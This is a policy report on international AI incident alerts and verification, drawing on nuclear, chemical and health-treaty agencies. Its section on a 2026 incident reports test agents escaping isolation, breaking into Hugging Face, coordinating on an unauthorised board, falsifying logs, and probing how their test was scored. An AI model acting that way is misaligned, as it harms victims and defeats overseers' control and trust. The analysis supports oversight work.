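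The Soviet delay in reporting the Chernobyl accident mattered because radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, especially in children who drink contaminated milk, and iodine tablets work best if people take them early. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April 1986, mainly because its own instruments had detected the radiation. No general treaty required the Soviet Union to tell other countries about the accident.

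The IAEA's members adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident. Experts had drafted them in Vienna in July and August. The convention on notification took effect that October and the one on assistance the following February.

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a government must "forthwith" report an accident that could send a significant amount of radioactivity into another country. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later the likely cause, the weather and its measurements. Every party and the IAEA name a contact who is available at all times. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a government ask other parties or the IAEA for help. They can decline, and the government that asked stays in charge of the work on its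 territory.

The negotiators could work quickly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet government also wanted to repair its reputation, and the conventions required little of states, with no inspections, limits on reactors or penalties. Five months is therefore a poor guide to how long a more demanding agreement would take, even after a disaster.

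The duty to notify also has gaps. "Forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and each government judges for itself whether a release is significant. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The IAEA asked governments where it came from, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The radiation was too weak to harm people elsewhere in Europe, so an accident in Russia might not have triggered the duty.

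The agency's role has grown since 1986. It opened a permanent emergency centre in 2005. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, governments complained that the agency mostly passed on what Japan told it, and asked it to analyse the likely consequences of future accidents as well.

### The rules for disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) works under more precise rules, the International Health Regulations of 2005. A government should assess an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event might become an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify WHO, so it can take up to three days and still follow the rules.

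Officials assess most events with four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must report the event. A few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported.

WHO can follow up news reports and other informal sources without waiting for a government to notify it, and the government must give a first reply to WHO's questions within 24 hours. This matters because a government that wants to hide an event is less likely to report it.

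WHO learned of COVID-19 from informal sources. On 31 December 2019 its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and its staff in Geneva saw a report on a mailing list for disease specialists. WHO asked China for details on 1 January and received a description of 44 cases two days later.

The Director-General can declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of outside experts. The committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020. It met again on 30 January, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

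An independent panel requested by WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, could have declared the COVID-19 emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before he did. If cases were doubling weekly, as early estimates suggested, they grew about 2.2-fold in those eight days. But the same panel called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments did little after the declaration. Many acted only in March, when hospitals in Italy were full and Tedros used the word "pandemic", which had no legal effect. An earlier declaration would have helped mainly if governments had been ready to act on it.

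WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The Director-General can now also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. This may help prevent a slow response like that of February 2020, but not hesitation like that of January, when a lower, earlier level of alarm would have been more useful. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

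The Ebola outbreak of 2014 led WHO to keep more people and money ready for emergencies. Guinea reported the disease in March, but WHO declared an emergency only in August, when Ebola was out of control in three countries. WHO then created a fund that can release money within a day and, in 2016, a permanent emergencies programme.

### Standing and improvised inspectors

Several missions to Iraq and Syria allow a rough test of whether permanent staff save time. These missions dealt with suspected or admitted weapons, but like emergency teams, they had to get qualified people to a dangerous place quickly.

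| Mission | Who went | Authorised | Arrived or began work | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | The IAEA, helped by a new UN commission | 3 April 1991 | 15 May 1991 | 42 |
| Iraq, chemical | The new commission | 3 April 1991 | 9 June 1991 | 67 |
| Iraq, biological | The new commission | 3 April 1991 | 2 August 1991 | 121 |
| Iraq, all weapons | The IAEA and a standing UN commission | 8 November 2002 | 27 November 2002 | 19 |
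| Syria, alleged attacks | A UN team of OPCW and WHO experts | 21 March 2013 | 18 August 2013 | 150 |
| Syria, declared weapons | The OPCW and the UN | 27 September 2013 | 1 October 2013 | 4 |

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission for Iraq by a resolution of April 1991. As a new body, the commission had to borrow experts, aircraft and equipment from governments, and its inspectors began work more than three weeks after the IAEA's.

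When the OPCW was called on to act in Syria in 2013, it already employed inspectors who were trained to work together. The Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council approved the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons on 27 September, and a joint OPCW-UN team reached Damascus four days later. By the end of October, the team had overseen the destruction of the equipment at the declared production plants.

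But the OPCW's staff had 17 days to prepare, because the United States and Russia had published their plan on 14 September. The staff dealt with one kind of weapon, while the commission in Iraq had to cover chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Syria had also agreed to cooperate, under threat of American air strikes, and had already sent a first list of its weapons.

The other Syrian mission in the table suggests that consent mattered more than staffing. The UN Secretary-General announced an investigation of alleged chemical attacks in March 2013 and soon had a team ready, but the team waited almost five months for Syria to agree on where it could go.

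Comparing Iraq in 1991 and 2002 probably gives better evidence for permanent staff. Both times, Iraq accepted a UN resolution within days and under military pressure, but in 2002 a standing commission with a list of trained inspectors needed only 19 days to start inspections. The UN had paid for the commission for almost three years before Iraq let it in.

Even the Syrian mission had to improvise. No agency owned ships for carrying toxic chemicals, so Denmark and Norway lent theirs, and the United States fitted out another ship to destroy the most dangerous chemicals at sea. A small permanent staff that borrows equipment seems a sensible model when an operation can take months, but an AI system out of control on the internet may leave only hours to respond.

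### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 the American company OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It used *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

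METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

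Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack publicly, on 16 July, but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts on 26 August. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials could have spent those nine days trying to interpret an intrusion from American computers, and the US government would have had no explanation to give them.

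One such incident has already crossed a border. In June, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about incidents like these. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The California law's clause on loss of control covers only cases that kill or injure someone, so the Hugging Face attack would have had to qualify under a different clause. Chinese rules give network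 operators between one and four hours to report major cybersecurity incidents, but those rules were not written for a model that misbehaves in its developer's tests.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such systems, a government can warn its rival only about incidents it happens to hear about.

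### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as a way to give notice of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent left the dispute over AI chip exports out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

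A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi approved a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

The two governments use different names for the subject. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls it "super intelligence" and says both leaders agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry calls it AI. This could become a practical problem if a fairly ordinary model causes an incident and one side thinks the channel is only for the most advanced systems.

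Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that each government would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. China's public summary did not mention testing.

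It is unclear whether the US-China dialogue on AI due in November took place, because by the start of December neither government had publicly confirmed that it had happened or been postponed. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during September's trade talks as the first dialogue (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposed that the two countries next discuss developers' duties before they release a system.

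The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but in the same interview he limited this to "major" military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The White House had not published an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, so it is hard to tell which version the presidents agreed on. None of these statements explains how the incident channel will work.

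### When to call, who answers and what happens next

Neither government has said publicly which incidents call for an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Among the experts who spoke to VOA, Triolo would include an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

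An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed the border, but probably not Chan's. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for early warning, because nobody can know in the first hour whether an agent inside a network will do damage. But it would also produce many more messages, some of them embarrassing to companies. Two levels could help, with technical staff handling routine notices and senior officials hearing only about dangerous incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

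Plans for staffing the channel are just as vague. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in each country's existing AI safety institutions. The finance and trade officials who run the economic talks now also lead the AI dialogue. They have direct access to their presidents, but a tariff dispute that stops the economic talks could stop the AI dialogue too. Negotiators could protect the channel by giving it a separate agreement and its own staff, much as separate agreements might have saved some of New START's data exchanges.

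It is also unclear what a government must do after it receives an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wants rules on which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and the consequences of failing to report, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Setting such consequences may be a mistake, because a government that faces a penalty for reporting late has a reason not to report at all once the deadline has passed.

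### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The real hotline was a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working ten weeks later.

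The memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The leaders sent written messages in their own languages, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding, and operators tested the line around the clock. The memorandum left the leaders to judge what counted as an emergency.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what they were doing, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the aircraft for an attack on Egypt. An AI channel would have a similar purpose, but Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, while OpenAI at first did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

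In 1971 the superpowers supplemented the hotline with an agreement to notify each other at once of an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. In 1988 each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Centre, staffed day and night, to exchange routine notifications. These centres are probably a better model for AI than the hotline, because technical staff who exchange messages every week will find it easier to interpret an alarming one.

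A communication line is also useless if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

### An incident worked through

Suppose an American company is testing agents one Saturday, and some of them enter the computers of an electricity distributor in southern China. The times below are invented.

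| Hours after entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The distributor notices the intrusion and reports it |
| 18 | Chinese investigators trace it to servers in the United States |
| 24 | The American company notices that agents have left the test |
| 30 | Officials in Beijing meet to decide whether this is an attack |

With no duty to report, the company might investigate for two days before telling anyone, so an American alert could not arrive before hour 72. If a law required the company to report within 12 hours, and American officials took two hours to assess the report, their alert would arrive at hour 38, still eight hours after the meeting in Beijing.

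China can get an answer sooner by asking. At hour 18, a Chinese duty officer sends the servers' addresses through the channel and asks who controls them. An American duty officer with a list of companies running large tests of agents could call those companies and reply by hour 26, so Beijing's officials would have the answer before they met. The agreement should therefore include a right to ask and a deadline for replying, as the health regulations do. China may hesitate to use this right, because asking reveals which intrusion its investigators have detected and how far they have traced it.

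Technical staff on both sides would then assess the incident. The American reply should include when the test began, which addresses the agents used and what the company has done to stop them. Once the company shuts the agents down, Chinese engineers can check whether the intrusion ended at the announced time. If it did, that would be good evidence that the company controlled the agents, but weaker evidence that the intrusion was an accident, since a government could also stop a deliberate attack and apologise. A history of honest notices about smaller incidents would make the explanation more believable.

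If the distributor's safety systems are intact, the duty officers may not need to wake either president. Help could be a list of the passwords the agents stole and the files they changed, which China could use without letting American engineers into its power network. China would probably want the investigation to draw on more than the company's own account. The United States could let METR or a similar group examine the company's logs and send the results to both governments. Both governments would have to accept the group beforehand, because the company could delete or alter logs while they argued about who should see them.

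## Founding, paying for and governing an agency

The OPCW could send trained inspectors to Syria at short notice in 2013 because it had spent 16 years building up its staff. A new agency would start with no staff. Its founders need to know how soon it could begin inspecting, what it would cost each year and how far its members could control it.

### From proposal to first inspection

| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
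|---|---|---|---|
| Main negotiations | 1954–1956 | 1980–1992 | 1994–1996 |
| Treaty or statute opened for signature | October 1956 | January 1993 | September 1996 |
| Took effect | July 1957 | April 1997 | Not yet |
| First inspection | About 1962 | June 1997 | None |

The first attempt to put nuclear energy under international control failed. The UN created an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but the Soviet Union vetoed the American plan for it, as Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?*. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, an agency to hold nuclear material and distribute it for peaceful use. Governments agreed on a statute within three years, partly because it offered technology to every member and imposed inspections mainly on those that took the agency's help.

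This quick agreement created an inspectorate that at first had very little to inspect. Most countries got their first reactors directly from the United States, which did its own checking, and the Soviet Union opposed safeguards until about 1963. The agency began to inspect whole countries only after the NPT took effect in 1970. Its Board approved a model agreement for these inspections in 1971, and the first agreement based on it, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, more than 18 years after Eisenhower's speech.

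The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. From February 1993, the signatories' preparatory commission in The Hague wrote manuals, bought equipment and trained inspectors, so inspections could begin within about two months of the convention taking effect.

The test-ban treaty's signatories also created a preparatory commission, in November 1996, and its staff started work in Vienna four months later. But the treaty has still not taken effect, because it lacks some of the 44 ratifications it needs. Russia, China and Britain had insisted on naming the states that must ratify, so that the treaty could not take effect without binding India, Pakistan and Israel as well as themselves. If the negotiators had copied the chemical treaty's rule, the ban would probably have taken effect in 2001, though without several of the countries most likely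 to test.

According to CTBTO figures, 33 people work in its on-site inspection division, although nobody can yet request an inspection. The division planned a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014.

A preparatory commission is worth copying because it lets recruitment, which is slow, begin at signature. A list of states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect is riskier, since any one of them can block it. Such a list makes sense only for the few countries without which the agreement would be pointless.

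### What an agency costs

The 2026 budgets in this table come from the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), a decision by the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2025), and the CTBTO's annual report. The staff totals for the IAEA and the OPCW are approximate.

| Body | Budget for 2026 | Staff | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification | About 2,500 | Roughly 300 |
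| OPCW | €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification | About 500 | About 100 |
| CTBTO | $139.3 million | 325 | None until the treaty takes effect |
| Biological convention's support unit | About $1.4 million for the whole convention in 2019 | Five officers in December 2025 | None |

The IAEA's verification budget averages about €57,000 for each of its nearly 3,000 visits a year, or €122,000 for each of the roughly 1,400 sites. These averages include the cost of the laboratories, cameras and analysts in Vienna as well as the inspectors' travel.

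The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 comes to €158,000 for each of the 210 industrial inspections planned that year. This overstates the cost of an inspection, because the budget also pays for other work, such as checking old chemical weapons. The 2027 plan adds 31 inspections and only €963,000 for verification, or about €31,000 per extra inspection, which is a better estimate of what one more inspection costs. Other costs also change between the two years, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the money goes on maintaining an inspectorate, however many inspections it carries out. A small agency that inspects rarely will therefore look expensive per visit, and cutting visits will save less than its members expect.

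Governments have nevertheless cut visits. All three agencies have *zero nominal growth* budgets, which stay at the same figure while prices rise. The IAEA asked for an increase in line with inflation, and its members' refusal removed €51 million over two years. The OPCW plans 210 industrial inspections for 2026, down from 241. India's *Administrative and Financial Matters* argued that the frozen budget could still have paid for 241, which India (2025) described as the normal level before the pandemic. The parties plan to return to 241 in 2027.

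A biological agency would require a much larger increase in spending. In December 2024 the United States suggested a lean organisation costing about half as much as the OPCW, according to CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024). That would be about €41 million a year, or roughly thirty times what the Biological Weapons Convention cost in 2019.

### When members do not pay

An agency can run short of cash even with an approved budget. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected about 84% of that year's dues, down from about 94–95% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. If total dues roughly equalled the budget, about $22 million was unpaid. The EU has urged every signatory to pay and supported concerns about how the frozen budget affects the agency's plans.

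The OPCW had 32 members in arrears in November 2025. It covers shortfalls from a working capital fund, which it aims to keep at €8–9 million, enough for about five weeks of spending. The United States usually pays about 22% of the dues, enough for more than eleven weeks, so the fund could not replace a full year's American payment. The IAEA nearly ran short of cash in 2023, before late payments arrived.

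Small bodies suffer most when members don't pay their dues. In March 2017 Russia, Britain and the United States jointly warned that the Biological Weapons Convention had only enough money to employ its support unit until the end of April, according to The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). The next year the parties cut a day from their four-day meeting. The Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics* reports that five countries, led by Brazil, owed more than three quarters of the debt. The sums were trivial for most governments. The support unit had estimated the cost of the parties' meetings for 2017–20 at $208,100, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*.

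The parties then created a working capital fund, and a year later it held about $275,000. BWPP (2019), a network that reports on the convention, credited the fund with making the finances more stable. BWPP also noted that another convention, on conventional weapons, had lost its support unit for lack of money.

The IAEA and the OPCW can take away the vote of a member that owes two years' dues. This works on states that care about voting, but it is slow to help an agency with five weeks of cash left. A reserve that covers a year of the largest member's dues would protect inspections much better. Founders should collect it at the start, when governments support the agency most.

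How members divide the cost also matters. The IAEA calculates dues for safeguards separately from the rest of its budget. According to the IAEA's *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026*, the safeguards part is €172.4 million, and some members pay a reduced, "shielded" share. These are mainly poorer countries, many of which joined for help with medicine, farming or power and have little for inspectors to check.

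### Seats and votes

Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board gives 13 of its 35 seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced member in any region that would otherwise get none of the 13. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region. The United States, Russia and China are therefore always on the Board, which gives them a reason to keep funding the agency. The countries with the largest nuclear industries also help write the rules under which they are inspected.

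An agency's board is hard to change once it has been set up. The IAEA's members agreed in 1999 to enlarge its board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

Every seat on the OPCW's Executive Council belongs to a region. Each region must reserve some of its seats for countries with large chemical industries, but no country has a permanent seat. In November 2025 Russia, which once declared the world's largest stockpile of chemical weapons, failed to win a seat for the third time in a row. Slovenia, Slovakia and Ukraine won the three available seats, according to Particle News' *Ukraine, Slovakia, Slovenia win OPCW council seats as Russia loses bid again*.

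A major power that keeps losing elections to the council has less reason to accept its findings or pay its dues. Still, many governments will think it right that Russia has no seat on the chemical weapons council while other states accuse it of using such weapons. A designer could guarantee seats to the main powers and bar every state from voting on its own compliance.

The choice between consensus and majority voting affects routine business as well as findings. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting on biological weapons. They could not agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure, and closed the meeting on the first day, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). The OPCW's members also prefer consensus, but they can vote when it fails. In 2021 they passed a two-year budget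 by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Under a strict consensus rule, any one of the 12 opponents could have blocked that budget.

### Changing the technical rules

Inspectors work from lists of chemicals, amounts and methods that go out of date. To amend the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a majority of all parties must vote in favour, none may vote against, and governments must then ratify the change. Technical changes to the convention's annexes follow a shorter route. The Executive Council recommends a change, and it passes if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference can still adopt the change by a two-thirds vote. An approved change binds every party after 180 days, without ratification.

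The parties first changed the lists of chemicals this way after someone poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not on the lists. They agreed to add the Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 27 months after the attack. That delay was tolerable because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but it would be too long for a treaty whose limits depended entirely on its list. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities advance on a timescale of 6 to 24 months.

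Negotiators have to decide which provisions a simplified amendment procedure cannot change. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes its rules on challenge inspections from that procedure, so a two-thirds majority cannot widen or remove inspectors' right of entry.

### Keeping the agency independent

Opponents of a strong agency often say that its most powerful members will capture it. The OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention while the American government was preparing for war. The United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. In April 2002 the members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

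The IAEA withstood similar pressure better. Backovsky and Bryson credit its effectiveness partly to a secretariat with enough autonomy to act as an honest broker, citing Mohamed ElBaradei's stand against the United States over Iraq in 2003. In 2005 the American government opposed a third term for him but found too little support on the Board and dropped its opposition. The two cases suggest that an agency's independence depends both on its written rules and on whether other members will defend its head.

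Rules on appointment and dismissal can still help keep an agency's head independent. At the IAEA, the Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval, and can reappoint them without limit. The agency has had only six permanent heads in almost seventy years. The OPCW's conference appoints its head for at most two four-year terms. The current head is Sabrina Dallafior (CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*). The CTBTO's members recently gave Robert Floyd a second term, which runs through 2029 (New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary*). A head who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please the members. A single term of six or seven years would remove that reason, and the agreement could allow dismissal only for listed reasons and after an independent hearing.

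Donors can influence an agency without winning a vote. The OPCW's work in Syria relies mainly on voluntary contributions, and the IAEA's 2026 plans include €159.4 million of activities that will go ahead only if donors provide extra money. A donor that pays for one inspection programme but not another partly decides whom the agency inspects. Compulsory dues should therefore fund inspections, and voluntary contributions should fund only equipment, training and emergencies.

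A powerful state can also weaken an organisation before it opens. Backovsky and Bryson describe how this happened to the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France promoted and which began work in 2020. The Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that ruled out developing "high-level AI norms or policy". For at least three years, the steering committee took this to mean that the partnership's experts could not study AI governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts and was plainly frustrated, so the account is partly an insider's complaint. It still shows that one sentence in a founding document can restrict an organisation's work for years.

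The opposite worry is drift, in which the staff pursue aims that the members never chose. In 2012 Hibbs made this kind of complaint about specialists who were redesigning nuclear safeguards without explaining the changes. Most of the IAEA's members joined for the sort of help it gives on cancer, food and plastic pollution, and they might not pay for inspections without it. That work is therefore not necessarily drift, even though verification takes only 39% of the agency's operating budget.

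Designers can limit drift by requiring staff to publish their methods and by bringing in outside auditors, as the CTBTO does with Kenya's Auditor-General. But close supervision by members also makes capture easier. The board should probably approve general methods and the budget, but not choose individual sites or edit inspectors' reports.

### Hiring inspectors and keeping them

The OPCW normally employs its professional staff for no more than seven years. The limit spreads jobs among nationalities and stops officials from becoming entrenched, but it also forces experienced people out. For every 100 inspectors, the organisation has to replace at least 14 a year. If each newcomer needs a year to become fully useful, about one inspector in seven is always learning. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain. The parties have sometimes let the Director-General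 keep people longer. A ten-year limit for inspectors and a shorter one for managers might keep most of the benefit while losing less experience.

States also have a say in who inspects them. The IAEA proposes inspectors to each country, which can reject any of them, and the OPCW's members can strike names off its list in advance. Governments insist on this right because an inspector may be a spy or come from a hostile country. Iran abused it in September 2023 by withdrawing its approval from several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors there, about a third of the core team. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, condemned the move but could not prevent it. An agreement could cap the number of refusals, or let an experienced inspector stay until the state accepts a replacement with the same skills.

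An AI inspectorate would have a harder time recruiting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, and estimate that senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, which is at least nearly four times as much. Hiring a hundred such engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, roughly half the OPCW's budget. International officials usually pay no national income tax, which narrows the gap but leaves most of it. The CTBTO, by contrast, had fewer than 5% of its posts vacant in 2025, probably because few private companies compete for experts in detecting nuclear explosions.

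Not every AI inspector would need to be a leading engineer, since an agency could employ technicians for routine checks and borrow a few specialists from universities and government laboratories. Borrowing them from AI companies would be riskier, because an engineer who expects to return to a company may be lenient with it or may learn a competitor's secrets. A seven-year limit on service would increase these risks, because every inspector would then have to find another job. The usual remedy is a *cooling-off period*, during which former inspectors may not work for companies they have inspected, but the agency would probably have to pay them for that time.

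### Closing an agency that has finished

Agencies can also outlive their purpose. UN inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, and the invasion that followed removed the government they had been inspecting, but the Security Council did not close their commission until June 2007. Staff want to keep their jobs, and governments rarely put much effort into closing a small agency.

The OPCW is a less clear case. Its largest task, overseeing the destruction of declared stockpiles, ended in 2023. It now has roughly half as many inspectors as in the early 2000s, which shows that agencies can shrink. But it still has thousands of chemical plants to monitor. If its members had closed it in 2023, they would also have had to assemble a new team for the suspected sites in Syria.

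An automatic end date guards against waste but may come at the wrong time. The INF Treaty's inspections ended on schedule 13 years before the United States accused Russia of cheating. A regular review seems safer. Members could vote every five years, say, on which tasks to continue, and the staff would have to justify each budget from zero, as OPCW staff already do. An agency with little left to inspect could keep its laboratory, its records and a list of trained people, and let the other posts lapse as contracts ended.

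## Checking limits on AI: where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but inspectors at an AI company would see rows of computers that look the same whether they are running a dangerous system or a harmless one. Anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" therefore has to explain what its inspectors would measure and whether they could do so in time.

### What an inspector would count

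Developers *train* an AI model by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's *weights*. The weights are the finished product, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Most proposals for inspection start from *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, though inspectors could also try to track models, data or researchers. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) or by counting chips.

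*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the usual case for regulating AI through compute. Large training runs need a lot of equipment and electricity, so outsiders have a chance of detecting them. Governments can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer. Compute can also be expressed as a number, which makes it easier to write into a treaty than the quality of an algorithm.

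Very few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Three companies make the fast memory they need, and TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all the processors. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and track it to the building where its owner installs it.

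Inspectors could instead search for secret data centres, the buildings that house the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips would be more reliable. These buildings may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites, so a rule that covers only large buildings could miss a large run.

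Advocates of limits disagree widely about where to set them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a maximum for one training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest is in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). The kind of inspection that could work depends largely on where in this thousandfold range the limit is set.

### How long a violation takes

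The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has a rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that, because the chips spend some of their time waiting for data. The time to reach a limit is then:

**time = limit ÷ (number of chips × rated speed × 40%)**

For 16 chips and a limit of 10^24 operations, this gives 158 million seconds, or about five years.

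| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors who visited the 16-chip site once a year would have several chances to notice a forbidden run. At the 100,000-chip site, a company could start a run in the morning and pass the lowest limit that afternoon. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for plutonium would be about a hundred times too slow there.

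Governments could not detect such a run, meet and respond within seven hours. They would have some extra time because a newly trained model does no harm until someone uses it. But once the weights exist, someone can copy them, and inspectors could not be sure of finding every copy. At large sites, inspectors therefore need either to monitor the chips continuously, with someone on duty who has authority to stop a run, or to approve each large run before it starts. At small sites, occasional visits may be enough.

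### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the declared work really produce the models and outputs that the company says it did?
- Do the declared models, data and code meet the rules, for example by passing a safety test?
- Is anyone using known data centres for undeclared work?
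- Does anyone have hidden chips?

They describe six *layers* of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | A supplier may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
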